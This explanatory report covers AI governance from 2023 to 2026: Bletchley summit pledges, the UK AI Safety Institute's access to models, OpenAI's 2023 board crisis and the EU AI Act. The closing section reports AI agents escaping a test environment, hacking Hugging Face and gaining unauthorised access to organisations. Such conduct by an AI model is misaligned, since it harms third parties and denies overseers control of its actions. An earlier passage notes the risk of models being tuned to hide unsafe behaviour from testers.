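Only Anthropic had published a policy on responsible capability scaling. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still writing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished one. No company met either the recommendation to let outsiders examine its training data or the one to prepare for severe misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. None did particularly well on sharing information with governments. All six met the recommendation to conduct research to advance AI safety, which Ó hÉigeartaigh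 and colleagues took as a sign that the recommendation was too vague.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, was harsher. MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) judged none of the policies "close to adequate", though it thought some were much better than others. It also criticised the government's requests for leaving out independent risk assessments. This second complaint is more serious, because a company could have scored 100 per cent and still been the main judge of its own risks.

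The G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes Britain and the United States, agreed its code of conduct on 30 October. Much of the 11-point code overlaps with the British guidance. Developers should test models throughout their life, report their abilities and limits, share information about incidents, protect model weights and label AI-generated content. The G7 also encouraged companies to apply AI to the world's major problems, which was also part of the White House commitments of July. The code is addressed to any organisation developing advanced AI, so it has a wider reach than the British exercise. It is less exacting, however, because the G7 did not ask developers to name in advance the level of danger at which they would stop. The G7 attached no penalties and at first could not check compliance. In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, began collecting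 reports from companies on how they apply the code, but reporting is also voluntary.

### Which labs gave access to their models?

The main promise of access came before the summit. In May 2023 Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street and got each to agree to early testing, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June he announced that their companies would give "early or priority access" to models for research and safety. Officials had negotiated those words with the labs but had not settled what they meant in practice.

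The government first asked for the model weights, which would have allowed a deeper examination than typing questions into a model. The labs refused because they feared theft and expected other governments to demand the same. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking for the weights had been a mistake.

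That left the tests running on the companies' own computers, where employees might watch them. Some researchers worried that a company could then adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. The labs agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers agreed not to enter classified information, and asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones, reasoning that a model able to give expert help with the harmless ones could also help with the dangerous ones. This is a sensible workaround, but it weakens Sunak's argument that governments could run tests that companies could not, because officials could use secret knowledge to design a question or judge an answer but could not put it into the model.

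The summit did not settle whether developers would give the AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given the AI Safety Institute the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. It listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies that had promised access. Google may have been the exception, since TIME later learned that the AI Safety Institute had tested Gemini Ultra before its release. The Commons committee's final report, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, also published in May 2024, still supported regulation by existing regulators but called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

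The record then improved, with one prominent exception:

| Model | Developer | When the institute had access | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google | Before release | Testers found no significant new risks, according to two of TIME's sources |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Before release | Anthropic disclosed the testing when it launched the model |
| o1 | OpenAI | Before release | OpenAI disclosed the testing when it launched the model |
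| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | After release in March 2025 | 60 parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Before release in 2025 | OpenAI fixed more than a dozen flaws that could have helped users make biological weapons |
| Claude Mythos | Anthropic | While Anthropic was withholding it from the public in 2026 | The institute published a warning about its hacking ability within a week |

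The entries for GPT-5 and Mythos come from CEPA, an American foreign policy think tank. GPT-5 is the best evidence for the voluntary approach, since government testers found dangerous flaws in the model and OpenAI fixed them before release. Outsiders can seldom tell how often this happens. TIME reported in January 2025 that, for security and intellectual property reasons, the institute often didn't disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them.

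The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about what counts as a release. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and within days offered it to all users of its free service. It called the release "experimental" and published its first, brief safety document 22 days after the release. A longer version on 28 April mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google told TIME only after further questions that it had shared the model with the institute after releasing it.

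The parliamentarians' letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, relied on promises made at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Google and other companies had promised there to report their risk assessments publicly and to explain whether governments had taken part in testing. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported the parliamentarians' complaint that Google had released the model without key safety information. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the institute. The parliamentarians had the better case on openness, since Google had left the public uninformed for weeks. Their case on access is harder to judge, because neither "early or priority access" nor the Bletchley text clearly required a company to share every model before release. Officials had no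 regulator or court to settle the question.

Testing would have gaps even if the labs cooperated fully. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that testers usually could not examine the training data, and that a company might change a model after the tests and give the public a different version. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Safety Institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science was too weak for tests to rule out every danger. He also said the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs, which was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". Needing the labs' permission for further tests gave the institute a reason to be tactful.

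### From a promised law to a security institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to give the AI Safety Institute the power to demand models and training data and, together with other regulators, to block unsafe releases. Labour came to power in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Its first King's Speech said the government would "seek to establish" such legislation but did not name a bill, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted. Officials were soon drafting one. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, cited media reports indicating that the bill would make the companies' existing promises legally binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence from ministers.

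The government then changed direction. In February 2025, two days after an AI summit in Paris, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) compared his emphasis on economic growth with that of the American vice president, JD Vance, who had told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. TIME noted reports from the same month that Britain had delayed its planned AI regulation to align itself more closely with the Trump administration. That September, Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that developers were still not legally required to share their models for evaluation.

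Sunak no longer presents voluntary testing as a step before legislation. He told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" because companies were working well with the testers in London. By then he had become an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic.

The institute has had more influence abroad than its legal position would suggest. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) found that seven more countries had set up similar bodies within two years. By mid-2026 the institute had access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to CEPA, but Britain had still not given it the power to impose decisions on them.

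## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and why did the board lose?

Fifteen days after the Bletchley summit ended, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who had attended it. The directors had a clear legal right to do so. They lost because OpenAI could not function without its employees and Microsoft's computers, and they had not convinced the staff or Microsoft that Altman had to go. Much of the evidence about their reasons comes from sworn testimony in 2026 in Musk v. OpenAI, a federal case in California in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of betraying its charitable purpose.

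### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, for the benefit of humanity. Its backers pledged $1 billion. OpenAI says that only about $130 million arrived, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, and it needed far more for computing and staff. In 2019 it created a business that could take investors' money while the nonprofit kept control. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, describe an arrangement with four layers:

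1. OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, had no owners. Its directors owed their legal duties to its charitable purpose.
2. The nonprofit controlled a management company, OpenAI GP, which had the right to run the two businesses below it.
3. OpenAI LP, a partnership, took money from investors and gave employees a share in future profits.
4. OpenAI LLC was a company below the partnership. Microsoft owned 49 per cent of it, and the partnership was the majority owner.

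The business was a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors signed agreements that put the mission ahead of profit, and OpenAI advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The board would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before that point.

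Microsoft had committed more than $10 billion to OpenAI without getting a board seat. Its president, Brad Smith, presented this as a strength. A week before the dismissal, he told a conference that a nonprofit deserved more confidence than a company controlled by one person, referring to Mark Zuckerberg's Meta.

OpenAI's board chose its own members, and shareholders had no vote. Under bylaws from 2016, a majority of directors could remove any director by written consent, without notice or a formal meeting. The board had six members in November 2023, so four votes were enough. Three members worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the board's chairman and the company's president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown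 University. Three other directors had resigned earlier. If they had stayed, the board would have had nine members, and four votes would have been one short of a majority.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors used their majority to dismiss Altman on a video call at about noon in California. They then told Brockman that he had lost his board seat too, although they wanted him to stay as an employee. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had at most a few minutes' warning.

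According to OpenAI's public statement (2023), the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. The directors gave no examples. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers went with him.

Employees heard competing versions of what had happened. Sutskever told a company meeting that it was not a hostile takeover. McCauley later testified at the trial that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

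On Saturday, with investors pressing for Altman's return, the directors agreed in principle to resign and take him back, but let the deadline for a deal pass. On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati wanted both men back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. The directors also discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, but Amodei turned it down. Sutskever confirmed the merger discussions in testimony covered by Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

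On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to run a new AI research team. That day 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the remaining directors resigned. Sutskever, a director himself, also signed, which left the other three opposed by almost the entire company. Even Shear threatened to quit unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

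The directors gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. The old board won some concessions. Altman and Brockman had to return without board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message to staff on 29 November, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

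### Legal power and practical power

Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, explained the board's legal position on the Monday of the crisis, when it was already losing power in practice. Altman has since told a podcast that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, he pointed out that the old board had technically rehired him and appointed its successors, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. The directors reversed their own decision, without being overruled by any court or investor, because the alternative was probably to govern a company with almost no staff.

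The employees had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would let employees sell some of their equity. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that some outside investors considered marking OpenAI's shares down to zero. The sale closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion by the chapter's figures, nearly three times the previous year's $29 billion.

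*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls OpenAI's employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders" because they had a claim on future profits and supplied things the company could not replace. OpenAI's founders had designed its structure to resist shareholders, who put pressure on a company by voting and suing, so it gave the board little protection against people who could leave. Aprill and colleagues similarly suspected that the employees' letter would have meant more if its signatories had not stood to gain from OpenAI's valuation.

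But money cannot explain every signature. Sutskever, who had helped to organise the dismissal, testified that he signed to try to save OpenAI from destruction. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Others may have admired him, and hardly anyone outside the board knew what he had supposedly done. The letter is therefore good evidence of Altman's power, but it does little to establish whether he had been honest with the directors.

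Microsoft's power came from its computers as well as its money. Much of its investment probably took the form of credits for its cloud service, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. Microsoft did not need to make that threat, because its offer of jobs to everyone at OpenAI let employees threaten to leave without risking unemployment. This made it much easier for them to force the directors out. Musk alleged that Microsoft helped engineer a coup against the board. Nadella testified that he made the offer because employees were already planning to quit, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. His explanation is plausible, since Microsoft had an obvious interest in keeping the team together.

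The board also failed to explain itself to people whose help it needed. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and Nadella could not get clear answers from them either. Courthouse News reported that he told the court OpenAI's handling of the dismissal was "amateur city". Shear, whom the directors had chosen, had to threaten to resign to press them for an explanation. The directors may have wanted to protect executives who had complained in confidence, but withholding their reasons from an interim chief executive was a serious mistake.

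The board might have lost even if it had explained why it fired Altman. Murati had experienced some of his conduct first-hand and later criticised it under oath, yet she wanted him to remain chief executive. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Someone could accept much of the board's case and still think losing Altman would do more harm than keeping him.

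### Why did the directors act?

Lack of candour is the best-supported explanation for the board's decision to remove Altman. In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had reported "psychological abuse" to the board and provided supporting screenshots.

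Witnesses at the 2026 trial described similar behaviour. For at least a year, Sutskever had considered trying to remove Altman. At the board's request, he wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati said that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive. Shivon Zilis, a former director, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that OpenAI had prepared to release ChatGPT without communicating with it. Toner testified that the board removed Altman over a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than for any single cause.

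Several of these witnesses had reasons to be hostile. Sutskever and Murati now run their own AI companies. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, while Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. But Sutskever owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he had a strong financial reason not to damage the company. His document predates the dismissal, so he did not invent its accusations afterwards to justify himself. These witnesses probably did not all imagine the same problem.

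In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on Sutskever's memos and on notes by Amodei, who had led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Amodei's notes, which Tech Brew says run to more than 200 pages, suggest that distrust of Altman went back years before ChatGPT, though Amodei is now one of Altman's main competitors. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the memos as an accumulation of "alleged deceptions and manipulations".

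Altman rejects the accusation. He told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The testimony is convincing evidence that the directors had stopped trusting him, but weaker evidence that he intended to deceive them on any particular occasion.

The law firm WilmerHale had reached a similar view of the breakdown in trust by March 2024. Taylor and Summers, who joined the board as part of the settlement, had hired the firm in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary published by OpenAI, they concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its "broad discretion", but criticised the directors for moving quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to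 respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI's new board treated this as a vindication, expressed full confidence in him and returned him to the board. But a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not required to, and the published summary does not settle whether Altman misled the directors. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI released no report, so outsiders could not check the reasoning. The New Yorker later reported that many employees and executives had expected a report.

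The role of safety is harder to judge. According to the summary, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security". But Toner objected partly to what Altman had told the board about safety processes. Both accounts can be true, because a director might have no evidence that a product was dangerous and still doubt that the chief executive would tell the board if it were. McCauley testified that she was increasingly unsure whether the nonprofit could meaningfully oversee the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

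Musk's lawyers gave a more specific example, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Their nonprofit expert, the Columbia law professor David Schizer, testified that no board should accept such conduct. He was asked to assume that the lawyers' account was true, so his testimony is not evidence for it.

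Less evidence supports the theory that the board wanted to slow OpenAI down. The New York Times reported at the time that some directors thought Altman was too focused on expansion. He had been seeking billions of dollars for a chip venture, which Sutskever opposed, and had announced several new products on 6 November. In October, Toner had co-written a paper describing how ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to hurry or get around their own safety reviews, and the paper apparently caused a conflict with Altman. But within days of the settlement Toner denied that the board had wanted to slow OpenAI's work, and WilmerHale reached the same conclusion. Disagreements about pace probably made the directors more suspicious of Altman without being their reason for dismissing him.

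The explanation that attracted the most excitement, a secret project called Q*, is also the weakest. On 22 November news reports said that OpenAI researchers had written to the board to warn it about the project, which aimed to improve AI's mathematical reasoning. The system could reportedly solve problems at primary school level. Q* does not appear in the directors' statement, OpenAI's summary of the review, or Toner's and Sutskever's reported testimony about their reasons. Researchers may well have been worried about the project, but there is little evidence that their worries led to the dismissal.

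### The outcome of Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded the rival lab xAI, sued in 2024. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and order OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI called the case sour grapes from a competitor. Altman testified that he and his colleagues had built an "extremely large charity", and his lawyers pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more if its board had done its job.

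On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable trust. The jurors never reached the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, so OpenAI won without a ruling on whether it had kept its promises or whether Altman had been honest with his board.

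The trial also revealed that the rules for dismissing Altman had changed. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, removing the chief executive has required the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors, according to Schizer's analysis, reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). This gives Altman more legal protection than he had in 2023, when a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. But the new threshold would not have saved him then, because all three outside directors voted to dismiss him.

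## Why did the European Union nearly leave the largest models to self-regulation?

On 18 November 2023, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, France, Germany and Italy proposed removing binding rules for models such as GPT-4 from the EU's AI Act. They wanted European AI companies to catch up with American ones, and they thought the law should regulate what people do with AI. Passing the Act against the EU's three most populous countries would have been very hard, so their proposal had a real chance of succeeding. Three weeks later, negotiators agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models anyway, with stricter ones for the most powerful.

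### A law designed for uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants was high-risk and had to meet strict conditions, chatbot makers had to ensure that people knew they were talking to a machine, and most other systems faced no new requirements. GPT-4 has no single purpose, so it fitted none of these categories until a company built it into a product. That company might then have had to answer for flaws in a model that it had not trained and could not examine.

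Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the Act, acknowledged in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023) that the technology had changed during the negotiations. He said that consumer applications that did not exist in 2019 had quickly gained huge numbers of users, and that legislators had adjusted the proposal.

An EU law needs the agreement of the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents national governments. The two negotiate with the Commission in private meetings called trilogues. In late 2023 Spain held the Council's rotating presidency, so it negotiated for the governments.

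Parliament wanted the Act to cover foundation models directly. According to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Parliament and Spain favoured a tiered approach with stricter rules for "high-impact" models. Developers of those models would have had to red-team them before release and accept outside audits afterwards.

### The breakdown of 10 November

In a Council technical committee on 9 November, several governments spoke against any rules for foundation models, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Spain therefore had no clear mandate when it met the European Parliament's negotiators the next day, and the negotiators walked out together.

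Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, thought at that point that the Act had at most a 10 per cent chance of passing. By the following Wednesday he had raised his estimate to 50 per cent, he told the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, *After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*). The negotiators had little time, because European elections in June 2024 would bring a new Parliament and Commission. They had scheduled the last trilogue of the year for 6 December.

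France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country to block the law. To pass it, the Council needed the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, and the three countries have nearly half of it. But the European Parliament also had a veto, and its negotiators rejected the three countries' proposal.

### What the three countries proposed

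*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a "non-paper" (an informal negotiating document) from Italy, France and Germany, proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. The codes could follow the principles that the G7 had agreed in October.

The mandatory part was the model card, a document in which every developer of a foundation model would describe how the model works, what it can do and where it fails. The paper suggested including the number of parameters, the intended uses, the results of studies on bias and the security tests that red teams had run.

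Outsiders would have learned something new from model cards, since OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size secret. But the cards' contents would follow "best practices within the developers community", so the companies would largely have set their own standard. The proposal did not require developers to run any particular test or fix the problems they found. A new AI governance body "could" write guidelines and check the cards. Companies would be able to report breaches of the code to this body, which would publish suspected violations.

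Sanctions would have come much later, if at all. After an observation period of unspecified length, the EU could have considered them if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and failed to correct breaches that others had reported. It would then have had to carry out an analysis and an impact assessment before setting up penalties. That would probably have needed a new law, and the AI Act had already been under negotiation for more than two years. Even then, a developer that published an honest model card for a dangerous system might have faced no penalty, because the sanctions would have covered only transparency.

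Verfassungsblog asked how a rule could be mandatory with no way to enforce it. It overstated the problem when it claimed that the plan had no external check, since the governance body could have examined model cards and exposed violations. Bad publicity might have influenced a company that cared about its reputation in Europe, but it would have been weak protection against one that thought the commercial gain was worth the criticism.

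The paper also rejected "a two-tier approach for foundation models", without giving a reason. This is puzzling if the aim was to protect European firms, because a high threshold would have exempted them. Mistral, the leading French AI company, had by then released one model, with about 7 billion parameters. By the usual formula for training compute, that model would have needed more than 200 trillion tokens of training text to reach the threshold that negotiators later chose, roughly 15 times what Meta used for Llama 3. But nobody had agreed on a threshold in November, and the governments may have been thinking of the larger models that Mistral hoped to build.

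### The case for regulating applications

The three governments argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, and that the Act had always regulated applications. Wired's *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (2023) quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, making the same case with the analogy that nobody regulates the programming language C even though people can write malware in it.

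The analogy with a programming language fits a harmless model that someone later misuses, but it fits less well when the model itself can find software flaws or help make a weapon. A capable model might give any customer much of the skill needed to write malware, which a programming language does not. The developer is also the only company that can change how the model was trained.

The plan to regulate only applications was meant to help European business, but it would have shifted compliance costs from model developers to their customers. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, pointed out that the plan could cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it. A small European company that built a high-risk product on GPT-4 would have had to meet the Act's full requirements, while OpenAI could have regulated itself as the model's developer.

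The governments' objection to "un-tested norms" was a better argument. The science of testing models was young, and a statute that listed specific tests would soon have been out of date. The governments were also right to worry about competition. Europe had few companies that could build large models, and a rule that only a rich American firm could afford to follow might have left it with none. Start-ups feared that the Act would "kill" them, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*.

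Those companies had political support. The German government championed Aleph Alpha, an AI company backed by the industrial groups SAP and Bosch. Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022 and was close to President Emmanuel Macron, led Mistral's lobbying. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, objected to a former minister lobbying on his old portfolio. Meyer reported that creative industries lobbied for model rules because they wanted developers to disclose their training data. The companies' influence helps to explain why the three governments turned against model rules so late, though it does not make the companies' arguments wrong.

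Voss thought the disagreement was narrower than it looked. He said even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, the same things Parliament wanted in the Act. The remaining question was whether anyone could punish a developer that ignored the standards.

### Did the OpenAI crisis change the outcome?

Supporters of binding rules immediately used events at OpenAI against the three-country paper. Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the crisis showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, said the lack of transparency and the dependence on a few influential companies showed that regulation was needed. Both spoke to Reuters for *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory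 debates into the limelight* (2023). In an open letter to European leaders, Marcus (2023), a cognitive scientist who had testified to the US Senate with Altman, asked them not to "gut" the Act.

The argument has an obvious flaw, because rules for models would not have prevented a fight over who controlled OpenAI. But the crisis did expose a weakness in codes of conduct, which depend heavily on whoever runs the company. OpenAI had three different chief executives within five days, and a legal duty would have bound the company under all of them.

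There is little evidence that the crisis decided the outcome. Parliament had walked out over the issue a week before Altman's dismissal, so the crisis could have mattered mainly by changing the governments' position. That position had not visibly changed ten days after the crisis began. Negotiators met again on 27 November and made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Spain said it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, a weaker position than the tiered rules it had proposed before the breakdown.

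Parliament was willing to compromise too. On 15 November, before the crisis, Benifei had discussed leaving the rules for foundation models to a future EU body, though Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* quotes him as saying that this was "not the desired scenario". By 27 November, Parliament's negotiators would accept a code of conduct if it came with basic legal duties and with binding rules for models with systemic risk (those that could cause large-scale harm), an arrangement much like the final deal.

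The deadline and a wider bargain gave France, Germany and Italy more concrete reasons to settle than the crisis did, although the crisis may have made self-regulation harder to defend in public. Dragoș Tudorache, Parliament's other lead negotiator, had said in mid-November that foundation models, police use of AI and the Act's enforcement were linked and needed a joint solution. In December, Parliament largely got its way on models in the first long session. The governments then won broad exemptions for defence and exceptions that let police identify people by camera in real time. The talks were private, so the bargain is inferred from the order of events.

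### The agreement of 8 December

Negotiators settled the rules for models after 22 hours of talks that began on 6 December, and agreed on the whole Act shortly before midnight on 8 December. Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach to models had prevailed. Under the agreement, codes remained a way to comply with the law but could not replace it.

| Subject | Three-country paper | Deal of 8 December |
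|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Model cards, with contents based on industry practice | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| Most powerful models | No separate tier | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents |
| Dividing line | None | 10^25 FLOP of training compute |
| Role of codes | Main form of regulation | Help with complying with legal duties |
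| Supervision | A governance body that "could" check model cards | A new AI Office inside the Commission, with independent scientific advisers |
| Penalties | None at first | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover |

Under the deal, developers of open-source models received exemptions unless their models posed systemic risk. The rules for models were due to apply a year after the Act became law, which gave companies time to prepare.

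The duties in the table apply to models. A developer must assess and reduce the risks of a powerful model, but it can decide who sits on its board, who owns its shares and who can dismiss its chief executive. Under the finished Act, OpenAI could have repeated its five days in November without breaching any of these duties. The law would not have helped a board remove a chief executive it distrusted, but it would still have required the new leaders to test the company's models and report serious incidents, which was enough for Benifei's argument.

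### The code of practice

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. Independent experts drafted a code of practice on how companies could meet them, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Under it, they are to assign responsibility for managing severe risks throughout the company. This brings the chapter closer to corporate governance than the Act, but it does not regulate who controls a lab.

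Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls it the most prominent developer outside the code. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still show by other means that they comply with the Act, and the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information. Mistral, whose interests had helped to inspire the three-country paper, accepted a code backed by the kind of legal duties that the paper had opposed.

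For the first year the AI Office could only work with companies informally. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, to evaluate a model itself, and to order a developer to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk. For an evaluation, it can obtain access to the model and its source code. In an extreme case it can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. The Commission can also make binding any promises a company makes during an inquiry. In 2023 neither Biden's executive order nor Britain's agreements with the labs gave officials comparable powers.

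The AI Office also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These reports could give the office evidence that is missing from a company's own documents.

The EU did postpone other parts of the Act. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to delay the rules for high-risk uses, and the Council approved the delay on 29 June. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into other products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The EU therefore delayed the rules for applications, which France, Germany and Italy had considered the proper subject of the law,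 but began enforcing the rules for models on schedule.

### The first use of the AI Office's powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office titled them "Simple request for information". Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they protected those models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. The AI Office separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a first request can expect a second before it risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

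The harder cases came from accidents during testing. That summer OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November it sent further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe.

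Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A reporting duty is of limited use for incidents that the company has not noticed.

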